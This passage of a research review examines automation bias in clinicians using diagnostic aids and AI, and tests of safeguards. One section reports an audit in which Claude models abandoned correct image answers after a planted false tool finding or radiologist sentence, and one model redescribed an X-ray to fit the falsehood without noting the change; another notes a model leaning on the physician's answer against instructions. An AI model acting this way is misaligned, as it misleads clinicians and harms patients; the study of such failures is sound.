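The medical trials do not isolate the effect of wording. Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong advice does harm, and they presented every planted error in the same written form. Teng and colleagues gave students explanations that were both false and authoritative in tone, so either the false facts or the tone could have misled them. In the Columbia study, language-model explanations affected laypeople more than anything else the researchers tried, but explanations add arguments as well as style.

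In Spitzer's experiment, longer explanations did not make wrong advice more persuasive, which goes against the simplest version of the fluency explanation. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning followed it about as often (30%) as those who read a short answer (25% to 31%), although the reasoning was three times as long. The experiment cannot show whether prose of any length misleads more than a label does, because even the short answer averaged 63 words and nobody saw a bare label.

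These figures also do not show that the reasoning helped radiologists catch mistakes, which is how Spitzer and colleagues explain its benefit. If it had, radiologists who read it should have followed fewer wrong diagnoses than those with the short answer. Much of the benefit probably came from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. In a separate analysis of cases where all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning and 96% with the list.

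A direct test would present the same wrong diagnosis to different groups of doctors as a label, a hedged sentence or a confident paragraph, while another group worked without advice. If the paragraph misled more doctors than the label did, the difference would be due to the writing. The test would also need to present a correct diagnosis in each form, because writing that makes doctors follow all advice more often could help them overall if the AI is usually right.

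Even that test would leave out the effect of conversation. An image-reading tool gives the same label whatever the radiologist thinks, but a language model's answer depends on what the doctor types. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions*, using 61 published case records, 92 real exchanges between clinicians and AI, and 21 versions of language models. As the title indicates, clinicians' input could lead the models to accurate or harmful decisions.

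This makes agreement from a language model weaker evidence than it seems. If the doctor in the emergency department types that she suspects a heart attack, the reply may support that diagnosis partly because she suggested it. She may then treat the reply as a second opinion when it largely repeats her own. If she is wrong, researchers would also struggle to classify her mistake, because she had the idea before she consulted the AI. Qazi and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the errors in advance, but when a doctor asks a chatbot about her own patient, the replies aren't fixed beforehand.

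### When an AI agent reads the advice

Language models increasingly work as agents that call on other software before giving their own answer, so they can follow a tool's wrong output just as a clinician can. Roy and colleagues defined errors of both omission and commission in their audit of imaging agents but measured only commission. They had four of Anthropic's Claude models answer 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images from the image alone, then asked each question again after introducing a false finding that contradicted the correct answer.

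The models received the false finding either as output from an image-analysis tool they could choose to call or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist in the conversation. The last two columns show how often a model that was right at first gave up its answer.

| Model | Right from the image alone | Gave up a right answer after the tool's output | Gave up a right answer after the "radiologist's" sentence |
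|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.4% | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 75.0% | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Opus 5 | 72.2% | 7.7% | 76.9% |

The false tool reduced every model's accuracy compared with no tool, by 75 points for Haiku 4.5 and about 6 for Opus 5. The stronger models' results overstate their resistance to false findings. Sonnet 5 didn't call the tool in seven of its 15 eligible cases, so it never received the false finding in those cases. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's output was true or false, which suggests that it mostly disregarded the tool.

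Roy and colleagues had expected the source to make no difference, because an earlier experiment found that clinicians did equally badly with wrong advice whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Their result cannot show that the models deferred to human authority. The radiologist's sentence was ordinary text that the model had not asked for, while the tool's finding was data that the model had requested, and either difference could have affected the result. Fluency is an unlikely explanation, since the sentence contained no argument. The samples were also small, with 13 to 18 eligible cases per model, although the researchers had planned to use 251 questions.

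The models' written reasons almost never mentioned the conflict between the image and the false finding. In one case, Opus 5 first described both sides of the diaphragm as normally domed, with no sign of overinflated lungs. After it was given the false finding, it described the same image as showing overinflated lungs and a diaphragm that had lost its dome. A doctor who read only the second answer would see a confident description of the image and no sign that the answer had changed.

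## Do clinicians fail to check, or check and discount what they find?

When Roy and colleagues gave Opus 5 a false finding, the model described the same chest X-ray differently. A radiologist who accepts a wrong "benign" label might similarly see the distortion on a mammogram and decide it is harmless tissue. Or he might never look at that part of the breast, because the label seems to make that unnecessary. Both are errors of commission, and the hospital's records would look the same.

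In her 1998 report to NASA, Skitka contrasted two explanations for commission errors. The first is "short-circuited analysis", in which people act on the aid's output before consulting any other evidence. A commission error is then a lapse of vigilance, much like an omission error, in which people stop watching for problems because the aid seems to be monitoring for them. The second is discounting, in which people consult the other evidence but give it too little weight because it conflicts with the aid's output. In that case the aid changes how people interpret evidence, and commission errors are a different kind of failure from omission errors.

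A reminder to check can help clinicians who aren't looking, but not those who have already looked and discounted what they found. Skitka wrote that if people discounted other evidence, remedies would be "very, very difficult if not impossible" to devise.

### The computer against the gauges

In the flight simulations, nobody had recorded whether students looked at the gauges before following a wrong directive. Skitka's group then ran three studies in which students didn't need to look, because written scenarios told them what the computer and the gauges each indicated and how often each was right. Students who still favoured the computer would have to be discounting the gauges, but if they didn't favour it, failing to look would better explain the errors in the simulator.

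In the aircraft scenario, students imagined that they were flying an airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to turn off, once for every combination of the computer's reliability, the gauges' reliability and the distance to the nearest airport (near or far). Following the computer scored +1, and following the gauges scored −1. The other two scenarios used the same scoring.

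| Scenario | Students | Choice | Stated reliability of each source | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 70 | Which of two engines to turn off | 90%, 80% or 50% | 0.01 |
| Car | 69 | Pull over or drive home | 90%, 80% or 50% | −0.01 |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | Shut down the reactor or keep it running | 90% or 80% | 0.04 |

(Elsewhere in the report, Skitka gives the highest reliability as 99%.)

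On average, students favoured neither source. In the aircraft scenario, most followed whichever was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people do not devalue gauges when they know what the gauges show, so the students in the simulator had probably not looked at them. She attributed errors of both omission and commission to a loss of vigilance.

Some students seemed to lean one way. In the aircraft scenario the two most common scores were −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka took as a sign that some people prefer gauges and others prefer computers. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges in another six, and the two were equal in the rest. A student who always followed the more reliable source would score zero over the first 12. If she also sided with the computer in every tie, her average would be 6 ÷ 18, or 0.33. The preference may therefore have been slight, and many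 of these students may have favored the computer only when the two sources were equally reliable. Personality tests did not predict which way a student would lean, since each scenario produced one weak correlation with a different trait.

The result may not carry over to clinics. The students had no time pressure and no other task, and they had to show that they understood both readings before they could choose. The averages are also imprecise. Scores in the nuclear scenario varied so much that the true average could be as high as 0.2, which would mean siding with the computer in about 60% of choices.

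The most important difference is that the students knew exactly how reliable the gauges were. A radiologist looking at a faint distortion has no such figure and has to decide whether it is a distortion at all. A "benign" label can influence that decision, whereas a computer message could not change a gauge reading printed on the page. The scenario studies therefore show that people don't simply prefer machines, but not whether people discount ambiguous evidence, which is the usual kind in diagnosis.

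### A preference for doing something

The scenarios also tested whether commission errors had anything to do with computers. In the flight simulations, the monitor's wrong directives always told students to act, while the gauges usually indicated that no action was needed. The students may have followed the directives because they preferred acting to waiting.

Skitka's group varied which source raised the alarm in the car and nuclear scenarios. For half the students, the computer warned of a fault while the gauges looked normal, and for the other half it was the reverse. Students in the nuclear scenario followed the source that called for a shutdown in just over two-thirds of choices, whether that was the computer (average score 0.36) or the gauges (−0.38). This tendency was strongest when failing to shut down might release radiation.

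In the car scenario, students preferred to pull over if they were in a safe neighbourhood, even when the less reliable source advised it. In a dangerous neighbourhood the preference disappeared. Skitka concluded that people tend to act when acting has little downside or when doing nothing could be disastrous.

In medicine, a precaution such as a second scan is often minor compared with a missed cancer or a burst aneurysm. Some clinicians who follow a false "suspicious" mark may therefore be guarding against a disaster, and they might respond the same way to a colleague's worry. This preference for caution cannot explain why a radiologist drops a recall because of a "benign" label, since he is then following advice to do nothing. It also does not fit the medical students who left a safe drug off the prescription because of false alerts. Skitka tested for the preference only on paper and called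 for a test in a simulator.

### Looking but not seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system and recorded what they checked. When something failed, such as a valve that leaked or stuck, an alarm sounded, a software aid named the fault, and the student ordered a repair. The researchers told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnosis before ordering a repair.

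The readings that could confirm or refute the diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and then appeared for 10 seconds. The researchers therefore had a record of every reading each student opened.

In the first experiment, 42 students worked with the aid and 14 without it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, while one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault. At the unaided rate, about three of the 42 would have misdiagnosed it anyway, so the aid probably caused about 15 of the 18 errors.

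Seven of the 18 students had skipped some of the readings they needed, as short-circuited analysis predicts. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Those readings plainly contradicted the aid, and the students had learned how to interpret them.

The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as if something had made them stop and think. Those who accepted the wrong diagnosis went through the readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues compare this to "looking but not seeing", in which a person looks at something without noticing it. These students still checked the readings but had stopped taking in what they saw.

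A student who noticed the contradiction and quickly dismissed it would also move on at the usual speed, so pace alone cannot establish that students missed it. In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each of 88 new students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis.

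| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped some of the readings they needed | 7 | 6 |
| Opened all of them but could not correctly report what they showed | Not asked | 4 |
| Opened all of them, knew that they contradicted the aid and followed it anyway | Not asked | 1 |
| Total | 18 (11 had opened every reading) | 11 |

Only one student fits Skitka's description of discounting, and he could not clearly explain his choice. Poor memory in general doesn't explain why the other four reported the readings wrongly, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar gaps in memory.

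Three of these four reported that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it had been much lower. They may not have taken in the reading at all and later supplied a value that fit the diagnosis, or they may have misread it at the time because they expected it to be normal. If they misread it, the aid changed how they read the evidence, as in discounting, but they never had the chance to weigh the true figure. Three people are too few to show which happened. Expectation also has much less room to affect how someone reads a flow value than how they read a shadow on a mammogram.

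In a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, also cited by Manzey and colleagues, pilots followed wrong advice about ice on the aircraft even though the feel of the plane contradicted it. Pilots feel how the plane moves without having to check a gauge, so failing to look is a poor explanation for those errors. They either didn't register the contradiction or gave it too little weight.

### What eye movements reveal about radiologists

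Radiologists don't click to reveal parts of an image, but an eye tracker can provide a rough equivalent of the Berlin record. In the mammography experiment that AuntMinnie reported, readers looked less often and for less time when the AI gave a false-negative suggestion, which fits short-circuited analysis. But a reader who glances at a distortion and accepts the suggestion that it is normal would also look for less time, so a short gaze can result from accepting the suggestion as well as cause the miss. An eye tracker also can't record what a reader takes in, the same problem that led the Berlin group to question its students.

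Matsumoto and colleagues tracked the eyes of three radiologists reading chest X-rays on which a box correctly marked a nodule or mass. With the box, the radiologists reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. The longer readings may partly reflect unfamiliarity, because the radiologists always read with the boxes first. In the mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists searched less of the breast with AI, so an AI's output can make people search more or less.

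In the gaze data, the radiologist who agreed with the display about 95% of the time also searched the images least. With the boxes, this reader spent a median of 5 seconds on an image and covered 53% of the lungs, while the other two spent 13 and 15 seconds and covered 74% and 86%. The short search was this reader's habit rather than an effect of the AI, since the same radiologist spent 4 seconds and covered 47% without the boxes. It left the reader more dependent on the display. These figures cover only the images with a correct box, so they do not show whether the radiologist ever looked at the lesions that the display left unmarked.

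The aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues provides evidence on this question without eye tracking. Its inexperienced radiologists were much less likely to rate a harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel, as certainly normal once the software had marked it. The marks pointed straight at these features, so the radiologists can hardly have overlooked them and must have judged them differently.

This is better evidence for discounting in diagnosis than anything in the scenario studies, but it has two weaknesses. A mark from a fairly accurate tool is evidence, so some increase in suspicion was reasonable, and the ratings do not show whether the increase was too large. The radiologists may also have looked at the marked spot without following the vessel far enough to see that it was a loop, which would be a failure to check rather than discounting.

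### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

A clinician can also learn that an AI is wrong from what happens to patients afterwards. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would use such evidence, in a task about treatment rather than diagnosis. The researchers recruited 241 physicians online for two experiments and, after excluding those who failed attention checks, analysed the answers of 105 in the first and 118 in the second. The physicians had worked for an average of 13 years in the first experiment and 11 in the second, and general medicine was the most common specialty in both.

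The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease, one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician gave or withheld the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since both groups had the same chances of recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

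At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
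| Second experiment: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The two groups differed only in their labels, so the labels account for the gaps of about 20 points between them. But no physicians worked without labels, so it is unclear how well they would have judged the drug without them. Their ratings of the useless drug suggest that they would have made mistakes anyway, because they rated it at 47 even for the patients whom the AI had called less sensitive. Most patients got better on their own, and people easily credit a treatment for recoveries that would have happened without it.

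Each patient's result appeared right after the physician's decision, so the physicians did not simply fail to look. But by following the labels, they changed what the results seemed to show. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would have seen about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 48% of the others, only because she gave the drug to more of the first group. If she just counted recoveries, the AI would appear to be right. To find its error, she had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but she would have left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

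The same thing can happen in the second experiment. A physician at the average treatment rates would have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients and about eight "less sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug. Consistent with this, physicians who gave the drug to more of the "less sensitive" patients rated it as more effective for those patients (correlations of 0.40 and 0.57).

An AI's mistakes can go unnoticed in diagnosis in a similar way. A radiologist who clears a woman because the AI's label is "benign" orders no biopsy, so he doesn't get the result that would have proved the label wrong. Clinicians also seldom learn outcomes as quickly as these physicians did. But they know the diseases they treat and can compare a label with the patient's history, while the physicians in the experiments could do neither. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been sensible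 there, and that their results cannot fully separate a bias from reasonable deference. They still think the recovery data should have made the physicians' final ratings more accurate.

In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they considered this system predicted how much of the drug they gave. This weakens the idea that people discount evidence because they think highly of machines, although the researchers note that stated attitudes may differ from those that guide behaviour.

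### How far the two errors share a cause

In 2010, Manzey and Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist who studied how people supervise machines, proposed a model that explains both errors through attention. As Manzey and colleagues summarise it, the person, the situation and the aid together draw attention away from checking. Someone who pays less attention will miss a problem if the aid is silent and accept a wrong diagnosis if the aid offers one. Paying less attention can mean leaving a reading unopened or opening it without taking it in, and the second case falls between Skitka's two explanations.

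In the second Berlin experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested how experience with the aid affects attention. They expected each correct diagnosis to make checking seem less worthwhile, and each visible failure to make people check more. Failures had a much stronger effect. Students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain the trust they lost after one wrong one. Those who had seen an early failure checked 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and they kept checking even after their trust had recovered. How carefully people check therefore does not depend only on how much they say they trust the aid.

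There is good support for the view that errors of omission and commission share a cause. In the second experiment, 10 of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had either skipped readings or failed to take them in. The questionnaires from Skitka's first flight experiment also support a shared cause. Students who felt that the monitor relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.66 for commission), as did those who believed that it made them more accurate (0.44 and 0.59). But the students answered after the task, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to fit their behavior.

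In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a similar simulation. During training, some experienced faults that the aid's alarm missed, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the misses relied less on the alarm afterwards and made fewer errors of omission, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully and made just as many errors of commission.

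If omission and commission errors both came from a general lack of vigilance, people who became more vigilant should have made fewer of both. People may instead learn to watch only the part of the aid they have seen fail and keep trusting the rest. The two errors could then share a mechanism but still need separate training. Bahner and colleagues also had only 24 participants, so they could have missed a modest improvement in commission errors.

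Attention probably explains less in medicine than it did in the Berlin experiment. Manzey and colleagues apply the model to "at least most kinds" of automation bias, so it may not cover the student who knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. He was one of 11, but the readings in that experiment had a single correct interpretation. When the evidence is ambiguous, such as a faint shadow or a loop in a vessel, more people can look carefully and still discount what they saw because of the aid.

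Errors of omission don't all come from inattention either. In the breast screening research, some readers noticed a suspicious feature but dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Clinicians can therefore make either error by failing to look or by misjudging what they see. A wrong label adds a further danger because the clinician may then see what it led him to expect, as the three Berlin students may have done when they reported a normal flow of nitrogen.

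## Do the same safeguards prevent both errors?

Researchers have tested several safeguards against these errors, and none has clearly reduced both. A short lesson about the two errors reduced students' errors of commission but not their errors of omission. Hiding an AI's doubtful outputs stopped clinicians from accepting them, but the clinicians then seemed to miss more disease than they had without any AI.

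### Teaching people about the errors

In her second flight experiment, Skitka tested several safeguards at once on 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. Each crew flew four simulated flights with the monitor, which failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. The researchers told a third of the crews that they could check the monitor's directives against the map and gauges, and told another third that they must. They told the remaining crews that they must check, and also taught them that people rely too much on automated aids, what errors of omission and commission are, and how to avoid them. Half of all crews also saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

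| Instructions to the crew | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the monitor | 3.84 |
| You must check the monitor | 3.31 |
| You must check the monitor, plus the lesson | 2.59 |

Crews who had the lesson made about a third fewer commission errors than crews with ordinary instructions, although they still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The "Verify" reminder had no detectable effect on commission errors. None of the safeguards detectably changed omissions, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all the crews.

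Skitka reports that the lesson also worked better than the order to check, but the gap of 0.72 between them could easily have arisen by chance, given only 32 crews in each group and such widely varying scores. The gap of 1.25 between the lesson and the ordinary instructions is probably not due to chance. The order may therefore have helped a little, and some of the lesson's benefit may have come from the order that accompanied it.

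A 1998 conference abstract on the same work reports the opposite, that training reduced omission errors. The abstract is probably mistaken. In both the report to NASA, which gives the average for each group, and the later journal article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

A likely reason for the difference is that a directive gives people a cue to apply the lesson. When the monitor reports that a gauge is in the red zone, a student who remembers the lesson can check that gauge, but when the monitor is silent, she has no cue and must keep watching the map and every gauge while steering. Omissions were also less common to begin with, so a modest improvement would have been harder to detect.

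Experiencing an aid's misses may do more to prevent omissions, as the small experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggested.

Nobody has run Skitka's comparison with clinicians and a diagnostic AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians trained in the use of AI still did worse when its advice contained errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the effect of these errors.

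### Adding a second person

The pairs in Skitka's experiment made as many errors of omission and commission as the students who flew alone. She had thought that a second person might notice what the first one missed, but she also cited research in which people made less effort on shared tasks. The co-pilots may have been distracted by the 75 multiplication problems the researchers gave them to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Both students also had the same monitor in front of them, so if both relied on it, neither was a good check on the other.

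Breast screening programmes often use two readers, and Sossavi and colleagues studied what the second reader does when an AI replaces the first. Radiologists' odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from another radiologist. Radiologists may therefore be more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague.

Despite that scepticism, final decisions were less accurate (before adjustment for the kind of patients in the study) when the AI read first, partly because it raised more false alarms than the human first readers. The odds of overturning a wrong opinion also combine missed cancers with false marks, so they do not show whether a second radiologist guards better against one error than the other.

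### Withholding doubtful outputs

The Beijing team that studied knee scans estimated the benefit of hiding misleading diagnoses by assuming that clinicians would then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. As in the researchers' 2023 experiment, the clinicians diagnosed the causes of respiratory failure and then chose treatments.

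Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and six with it. The AI was a real model, and 75% of its predictions were right. From its 135 predictions, the researchers picked out 28 that were right only about 10% of the time. Half the clinicians saw these predictions, and the other half saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. Everyone saw the remaining predictions, which were mostly right.

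On the 28 bad predictions, clinicians were right 66% of the time without AI, 56% when they saw the prediction and 64% when the model withheld it. Withholding the prediction therefore brought accuracy almost back to the unaided level, but clinicians made different mistakes. The table applies these results to 200 hypothetical judgements, with the disease present in half of them.

| | No AI | Bad prediction shown | Bad prediction withheld |
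|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases missed, out of 100 present | 39 | 44 | 46 |
| Diseases wrongly diagnosed, out of 100 absent | 27 | 43 | 21 |
| Total mistakes | 66 | 87 | 67 |

Showing clinicians the bad predictions mainly led them to diagnose diseases that patients did not have, which is an error of commission when the clinician adopts the model's claim. Withholding the predictions removed this effect. But clinicians who saw "the model defers to you" made fewer diagnoses than unaided clinicians, both correct and false, so they missed more diseases. In effect, they needed stronger evidence before making a diagnosis. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that radiologists also need stronger evidence when screening software marks nothing.

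The rise in missed diagnoses from 39 to 46, which Jabbour and colleagues report as an 18% increase, could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by a statistically significant 35%. Treatment accuracy also recovered less than diagnostic accuracy. Treatment accuracy was 64% without AI, 53% with the bad predictions and 58% when the model withheld them.

Withholding bad predictions was still better overall than showing them, because it prevented 22 false diagnoses per 100 judgements of healthy patients and added only two misses. The trade-off appears when withholding is compared with using no AI. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much harm each mistake does. An unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does less harm than untreated pneumonia.

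A missed diagnosis can also change from one type of error to the other without helping the patient. If the model wrongly gives pneumonia a low score and the doctor accepts it, she makes an error of commission. If the model withholds the score and she misses the pneumonia because she takes the lack of a score as reassurance, she makes an error of omission. A hospital that counted only the wrong outputs its doctors accepted would record fewer errors in the second case.

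The researchers had tried to prevent clinicians from reading anything into the message. Before continuing, each clinician in that group had to choose its correct explanation, which was that the model might or might not have identified the condition and was not reporting a result. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may still have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent. They also suggest that the diagnoses shown may have come to mind more easily than the missing one, or that the message may have made the case seem harder, causing clinicians to reason more slowly, which some research links to more mistakes.

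The difficulty explanation fits the results least well. Clinicians rated cases with a withheld prediction as slightly harder (1.27 on a four-point scale, against 1.17 without AI). But if harder cases simply led to worse reasoning, both misses and false diagnoses should have risen, whereas false diagnoses fell.

Withholding predictions may also affect professions differently. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants missed 32% of diseases without AI, 48% with bad predictions and 42% when the model withheld them. Physicians missed 41%, 43% and 48% in the same conditions, so they missed more when they saw the message that a prediction was withheld than when they saw a bad prediction. The groups were too small for the researchers to test these differences.

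A real system would probably do worse than the one in this experiment, because the researchers knew which predictions were bad and hid nearly all of them without hiding many good ones. Software would have to estimate which predictions are bad and, like the rule proposed for the knee scans, would probably still show mistakes made with high confidence. The cases without AI also came first, so practice or tiredness could account for part of any difference from the baseline.

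### Deciding before seeing the AI

Cognitive forcing is a safeguard that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, usually by having them commit to their own answer first.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited online. They looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. On a quarter of the meals, a simulated AI failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and recommended replacing a different one. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them or answer on their own first.

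When the AI was wrong, participants chose the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 27% with cognitive forcing, compared with 49% without AI. The three ways of forcing them to think worked about equally well. Participants in the cognitive forcing conditions followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw it immediately. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion.

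Across all meals, participants with forcing were right 57% of the time and those without it 56%. Since forcing prevented many mistakes when the AI was wrong, it must have caused nearly as many when the AI was right. The experiment does not separate errors of omission from errors of commission, because the AI overlooked the right ingredient and recommended a wrong one on the same meals.

The same pattern appeared among specialists. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's assessments with the image, and others saw them only after recording their own. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds when it disagreed. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion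 when they disagreed with it. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so keeping their first answers also meant rejecting good advice.

Deciding before seeing the AI's output took these radiologists no extra time. Seeing the output first had minimal influence on their judgments of findings that could threaten the animal's life, perhaps because they were already judging those findings more independently.

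Evidence from outside medicine is mixed. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who decided before seeing the AI's recommendation were more accurate mainly when it was wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of biased recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

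When a doctor decides before consulting a language model, that decision can influence the model as well as the doctor. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with theirs. Physicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% after revising their answers. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85%, but this 3-point difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

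The researchers had told the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it relied on that answer anyway. A doctor who types in her own diagnosis and gets agreement may therefore not have an independent check. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the advice, so their trial shows what physicians may lose by deciding first when the AI is good, but not how much deciding first protects them from bad advice. After seeing the AI's advice, physicians who had decided first raised their score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

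None of these experiments measured omissions separately. In principle, having doctors decide before they see the AI's output should prevent omissions, since the absence of an AI warning can't reassure them at that stage. But breast screening readers were also supposed to study the images before looking at the software's marks, and they still caught fewer of the unmarked cancers. Readers who know that a second check is coming may search less carefully the first time.

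### The AI as second reader

In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments read 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse). For each X-ray, the doctor first said whether it showed a pneumothorax, or chose a CT scan if unsure. The doctor then saw the AI's version of the image, with a box around any pneumothorax, and decided whether to order a scan.

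On the five subtle cases, doctors answered "no" 339 times before seeing the AI's box. They then ordered a scan in 211 of those instances (62.2%). In the other 128 they did not, although the box was correct, which Goddard would call an error of dismissal.

The study's reported rise in the share of subtle cases caught, from 54.8% to 85.0%, overstates the AI's contribution. The first figure leaves out 183 answers in which an unsure doctor had already chosen a scan. If those count as caught, the share before the AI's help was 70.6%, and the AI added about 14 percentage points instead of 30. Doctors' answers before and after the AI's help also contradicted each other in 30.2% of cases, partly because the form had no way to record that the AI had prompted a scan.

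The AI's output was correct on every image, so the study cannot show whether deciding first protects doctors from a wrong box or a missing one. On healthy patients, unsure doctors chose a scan 164 times before seeing the AI's output, and dropped it 57 times after the AI marked nothing. Dropping the scan was correct because the AI was right, but if the AI had missed a pneumothorax, it would have been an error of omission, even though the doctor had decided first.

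### Changing the display or the record

An AI can also come with a warning about its reliability. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half of the physicians who received flawed advice from ChatGPT also saw its accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating was an average from three other companies' language models or model families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

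The score covers each whole answer, so it does not show whether the warnings kept physicians from adopting wrong claims or helped them notice omissions. Researchers also wrote the errors into the advice, and other language models may be good at spotting mistakes of that kind. If ChatGPT made a mistake that the other models shared, the light could be green, giving the physician a second wrong output to trust.

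Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested two simpler changes. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. They worked first without AI and then with what they believed were three different AI systems, which labelled every image "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers had written the labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

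For one system, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. For another, they said the company deleted it after each reading. The last system kept its results and drew a box around the suspicious area on every image it called abnormal.

| Wrong decisions by radiologists | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
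| Cancer labelled "normal" (4 patients): no scan ordered | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Healthy patient labelled "abnormal" (8 patients): scan ordered | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

In both rows, a radiologist who adopts the label makes an error of commission, so the experiment compares two kinds of commission error and does not test omissions. Neither change clearly reduced both kinds.

Deleting the AI result reduced unnecessary scans from 86.0% to 80.5%, a statistically significant drop, but the fall in missed cancers from 33.0% to 26.7% was not significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are reluctant to disagree with an AI when the record will show that they did. Adding a box produced a statistically significant fall in missed cancers, but the smaller fall in unnecessary scans could be due to chance.

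It is surprising that boxes helped radiologists catch cancers the AI missed, since the AI drew no box on images it called normal. The researchers' explanation is that the boxes saved radiologists effort on the images that had them, leaving more attention for the rest. In the breast screening trial, by contrast, readers complained that false marks distracted them. Which effect is larger may depend on the number and accuracy of the marks.

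The results depend on very few readings. One of the six radiologists guessed the purpose of the experiment, so the researchers excluded that person. With five radiologists, the difference between 86.0% and 80.5% is about two of 40 readings, and the difference between 33.0% and 20.7% is two or three of 20. The readings with boxes always came last, so practice might explain part of the improvement.

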